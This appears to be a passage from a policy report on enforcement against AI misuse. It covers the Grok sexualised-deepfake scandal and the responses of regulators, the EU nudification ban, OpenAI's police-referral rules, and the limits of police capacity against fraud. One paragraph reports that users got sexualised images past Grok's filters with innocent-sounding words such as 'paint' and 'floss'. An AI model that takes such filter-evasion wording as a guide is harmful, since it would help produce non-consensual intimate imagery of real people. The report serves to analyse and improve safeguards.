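Enforcement has also affected who could use a model. OpenAI originally kept developers on a waiting list for GPT-3 and the other models it offered them. It ended the waiting list partly because it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The same reasoning could justify delaying a release when an abuse team isn't ready, but the published examples don't include a delay caused by an abuse team finding more fraud, harassment or spam.

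Anthropic's investigators already try to measure uplift after the fact by asking in their report how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. They compared the dating apps with a 2025 case, in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for scammers, and found that the new operation was much larger. But comparing two criminal operations can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more funding. To do that, Anthropic could run a simulation like its influence-campaign test before releasing a new model, giving the dating studio's instructions to both the new model and an old one.

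## When regulators and police have to act

An abuse team can protect people only if its company is willing to act and does so in time. Otherwise, regulators and the police have to step in, as they had to in January 2026 after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images.

### How Grok came to undress people

People can use Grok in its own app, in a private chat on the social network X, or by tagging the account @Grok in a public thread on X. Public tagging caused most of the harm, because @Grok posts its pictures in the thread, where anyone can see them, including the person they show.

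The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published on 11 June. From August 2024, Grok could generate images, and by about April 2025 users could ask @Grok to edit photographs. Reports of people using it to undress women in photographs first appeared that May. In July, xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a real person's face recognisable after an edit.

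On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. In the following days, users found that innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss" got sexualised pictures past the filters. On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, estimated to be aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. X Corp., which runs the social network, started its crisis protocol the same day.

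Nobody knows exactly how many such images Grok made. The Commissioner cites press reports of more than 6,000 an hour, or over 140,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Commissioner took no position on the total, but the companies did not deny that the images existed.

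xAI introduced its main restrictions on 8 January. It blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it extended the block to the other versions of Grok. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

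The restrictions seem to have helped, though not enough. The research group AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from late December. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%, though part of that drop may be because some users lost interest. In March, X Corp. told the Commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but it didn't give the starting number.

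The Commissioner criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce technical fixes. If Grok was making 6,000 images an hour, it made about 1.6 million in the 11 days from 28 December to 8 January. An abuse team that takes 11 days to stop a slow romance scam may still save the victim's money, but a sexualised image can humiliate someone within minutes.

### What xAI had assessed beforehand

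xAI's usage policy already prohibited much of this. It forbade sexualising children and "[d]epicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". The second rule may not cover a picture of an adult in a bikini, and the Commissioner noted that the terms didn't clearly forbid sexualised deepfakes of people who had consented. Neither company had a way to check consent.

X Corp. carried out a privacy impact assessment for the image model that Grok used from December 2024, but it didn't update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after that model's release and well after the scandal.

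xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that the account only gave people another way to use existing features and involved no new processing of data. The Commissioner agreed about the data but not about the risk, because a picture from the app stays private unless the user shares it, whereas @Grok publishes its pictures automatically.

xAI did foresee sexual exploitation and blackmail. It planned to limit how much people could do without logging in, so that offenders would have to use accounts it could ban. But it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and didn't consider that a large number of users might make them. This is an easy mistake to make with high-volume misuse. A ban can stop one persistent offender, but it does little about hundreds of thousands of people who each make a few pictures.

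xAI's frontier safety framework would not have corrected the mistake, because it concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A simple test before release might have. Testers could have taken photographs of consenting adults, asked for edits in the indirect language that people use to get round filters, and counted how many sexualised pictures came back with a recognisable face. Repeating the test in July 2025 would have shown whether the better likenesses in Grok Imagine had made it more useful for this kind of abuse. By June 2026, xAI was exploring more pre-release evaluations.

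The case shows that a usage policy gives people little protection unless the company backs it with working safeguards and a quick response. It doesn't show that other developers are equally slow. xAI's sister company owned the network where the pictures spread, and few developers can publish a model's output to so many people at once. But outsiders noticed the abuse and could estimate its scale because the pictures were public. They can't sample the private messages in a romance scam, so the lack of a similar scandal at another company is weak evidence that its enforcement works.

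### What the regulators did

| Authority | First steps | Outcome to date |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok between 10 and 16 January | All three restored access by 1 February. |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January | The investigation was still open in October, with no finding. |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Opened an investigation on 15 January | In June, the Commissioner found that both companies had broken privacy law and that the problem was unresolved. |
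| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | The investigation had not ended in a penalty by early December. |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices on 3 February as part of a wider investigation | Musk missed a hearing in April, and the investigation continued. |

National blocks were the fastest measures but also the least targeted. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off every Grok user, including those who had never made a sexualised image. But a block gives a company an immediate reason to change its product, and Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after X or xAI introduced or promised further safeguards.

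Canada's investigation was slower but produced a detailed account of what had gone wrong. The companies argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this because the companies had built, hosted and commercially offered the tool. Forbidding something in a usage policy doesn't transfer all of a company's legal responsibility to its users.

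The Commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, pointing to improved filters and tighter limits for people who didn't pay, but committed to annual audits by an independent third party and regular checks for deepfakes that get past the safeguards. The Commissioner considered the new measures encouraging but found no proof yet that they were effective.

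In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed in October to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography without proof of age, and X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it. An investigation can therefore improve a service before the regulator reaches a decision. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

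That power has a gap, because Britain's Online Safety Act has limitations in relation to AI chatbots, which Ofcom (2026) set out in a February update. Ofcom is investigating X as a social network. Britain's data protection regulator also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, and data protection law doesn't depend on whether a picture appears on a social network.

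### The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that this includes "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, the ban covers three kinds of conduct:

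- putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content;
- putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it;
- using a system to make such content.

The rule on safety measures matters most for general-purpose tools like Grok. It works somewhat like a release gate for one kind of everyday misuse, because a company can't lawfully offer an image model in the EU until it has reasonable safeguards. A sentence in a usage policy would probably not count as a reasonable safeguard.

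The ban doesn't set a capability threshold, however, and a company could perhaps argue that a filter was "reasonable" even if users sometimes got round it. In March, the European Parliament had proposed exempting systems with "effective" safety measures, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply are open for public comment until 8 January 2027.

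The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go directly to court, so victims don't have to wait for a regulator to notice a problem.

The Grok case probably prompted the ban, or at least sped it up. Diario Libre's *Entra en vigor la prohibición de la UE contra los "deepfakes" sexualizados* (2026) reports that the EU acted after worldwide outrage over Grok. The timing is consistent with this, since Parliament proposed the ban two months after the scandal, as an addition to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act. But nudification apps existed long before Grok. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, justified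 the ban by the harm such apps do to people, "overwhelmingly women".

A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law, but a fine is a bigger threat to a company with staff and revenue in Europe than to an anonymous website that can reopen under another name.

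The Commission has therefore also asked Apple, Google and Meta, through which people find these apps, how they prevent the apps from spreading. Diario Libre notes that the requests don't imply that the companies broke the law, but they could lead to investigations and fines. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing images after the harm had happened was far from enough.

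Before the Grok scandal, the EU's Digital Services Act already required very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Vergnolle (2026) argues that this duty should have helped prevent what happened on X. Her paper, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules. If she is right, the new ban won't help unless regulators enforce it faster than they enforced the older law.

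### When developers tell the police

Regulators deal with companies, but only the police can arrest a user. The killings at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, tested OpenAI's rules on when to contact the police. Although the attack had nothing to do with fraud, it shows how hard it is for a company to decide which users to report.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's account about eight months earlier but had not told the police. Its own rules required a credible and imminent plan for a referral, and its reviewers did not see one.

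OpenAI has since loosened those rules, O'Leary told Canada's AI minister. A user may be dangerous without telling a chatbot the target, method and time of an attack. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contact with the Canadian police and to get better at finding banned users who return. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings.

More flexible criteria also lead to more mistaken referrals. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and one belongs to a future attacker. They might miss him if strict rules lead them to refer only 20 accounts, but include him if looser rules lead them to refer 200. The police would then have 199 other people to look into, most of whom were perhaps writing fiction or venting their anger. Reviewers can't easily avoid this, because so few people who talk about violence go on to commit it.

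Romance scams rarely meet OpenAI's criteria for reporting to the police, however good the evidence, and a report on a single account might not help the police much anyway. A file that connects hundreds of accounts, phone numbers and payments would be more useful, and OpenAI did share technical indicators with the authorities when it banned the scam network in Poipet.

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, but they have no comparable general duty to report scams they find. Such a duty might reveal networks that cheat people through several companies' services, but it would also add to the work of police forces that already can't investigate most of the fraud reported to them.

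### Whether the police can handle mass fraud

Britain's police were struggling with fraud before AI chatbots became popular. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported that fraud made up 41% of crime against individuals in England and Wales. A national survey estimated that there were 3.8 million frauds a year. About 4,800 offences led to a charge or court summons in the year to March 2022, or roughly one for every 800 frauds. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

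The gap had several causes. Most victims never report the crime, and police have very little time for those who do. The British government's 2023 fraud strategy acknowledged that fraud received less than 1% of police resources. The government also estimated that more than 70% of fraud had an international element. A detective in Leeds can't arrest someone in Poipet, Cambodia, and asking another country for evidence or an extradition can take longer than the scam itself.

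Police in the United States face the same problem. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. If each took ten hours to investigate, the work would occupy about 4,800 people full-time for a year (at 1,800 hours each), and investigating criminals abroad takes far longer. Police therefore have to choose which cases to pursue, and a case involving one lost payment of $2,000 is unlikely to come first, even if the same gang has cheated thousands of other people.

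Stolen money is easier to recover when victims report quickly. In 2024, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money took up about 3,000 cases and froze $562 million, 66% of the money at stake in them. But the frozen money was only about 3% of the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported that year, and the team handled fewer than 1 in 250 complaints.

Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund people whom scammers trick into transferring money to another British account, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Romance scam victims can get refunds even if the police never identify the scammer. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, so scammers have a reason to ask for those instead.

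Police can sometimes reach the people who run scam compounds. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running compounds where forced workers defrauded people around the world. They also moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin, almost as much as Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2024. The company denied wrongdoing. In January 2026, Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China rather than to the United States. One successful case can matter more than thousands of small ones, but it depends on years of work and on governments that may have other priorities.

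### What AI has changed for the police

These limits predate AI, but AI can make them worse. If AI lets a scam run with fewer workers, there may be fewer witnesses and no large compound for the police to raid. A group that can write convincingly in any language can look for victims in whichever countries investigate least. It can also produce new photographs and documents for each victim, which makes it harder for the police to connect complaints.

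Official fraud statistics can't yet show how large these effects are. Victims usually don't know whether AI wrote the messages they received, and a rise in complaints could have many other causes. The police can also use AI to translate conversations and look for links between cases, so the technology won't necessarily widen the gap.

The extra work is easier to see with sexualised images. Police in Ireland, a country of about 5 million people, had about 200 investigations involving the chatbot Grok by 14 January 2026 and 244 by early March, around half of them related to child sexual abuse material. Some of the offenders might have used another app if Grok had refused, but Grok made the abuse much easier to commit.

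Since the police can't pursue most scammers, regulators have started putting more pressure on the platforms where scammers find their victims. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026), the European Commission issued preliminary findings on 3 December that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Millions of these ads had appeared on users' screens billions of times. Some used AI-generated images or videos of public figures to promote fake investments.

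The Commission found that Meta hadn't properly assessed how likely or severe the harm was, and that the risk had stayed much the same through four annual risk assessments. Meta also hadn't adapted its systems to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk. Unlike a gang in Cambodia, Meta has a business in Europe to protect, and it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

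Even this route is slow. The Commission opened its case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, to which Meta can still respond. In that time, AI developers released several generations of models.
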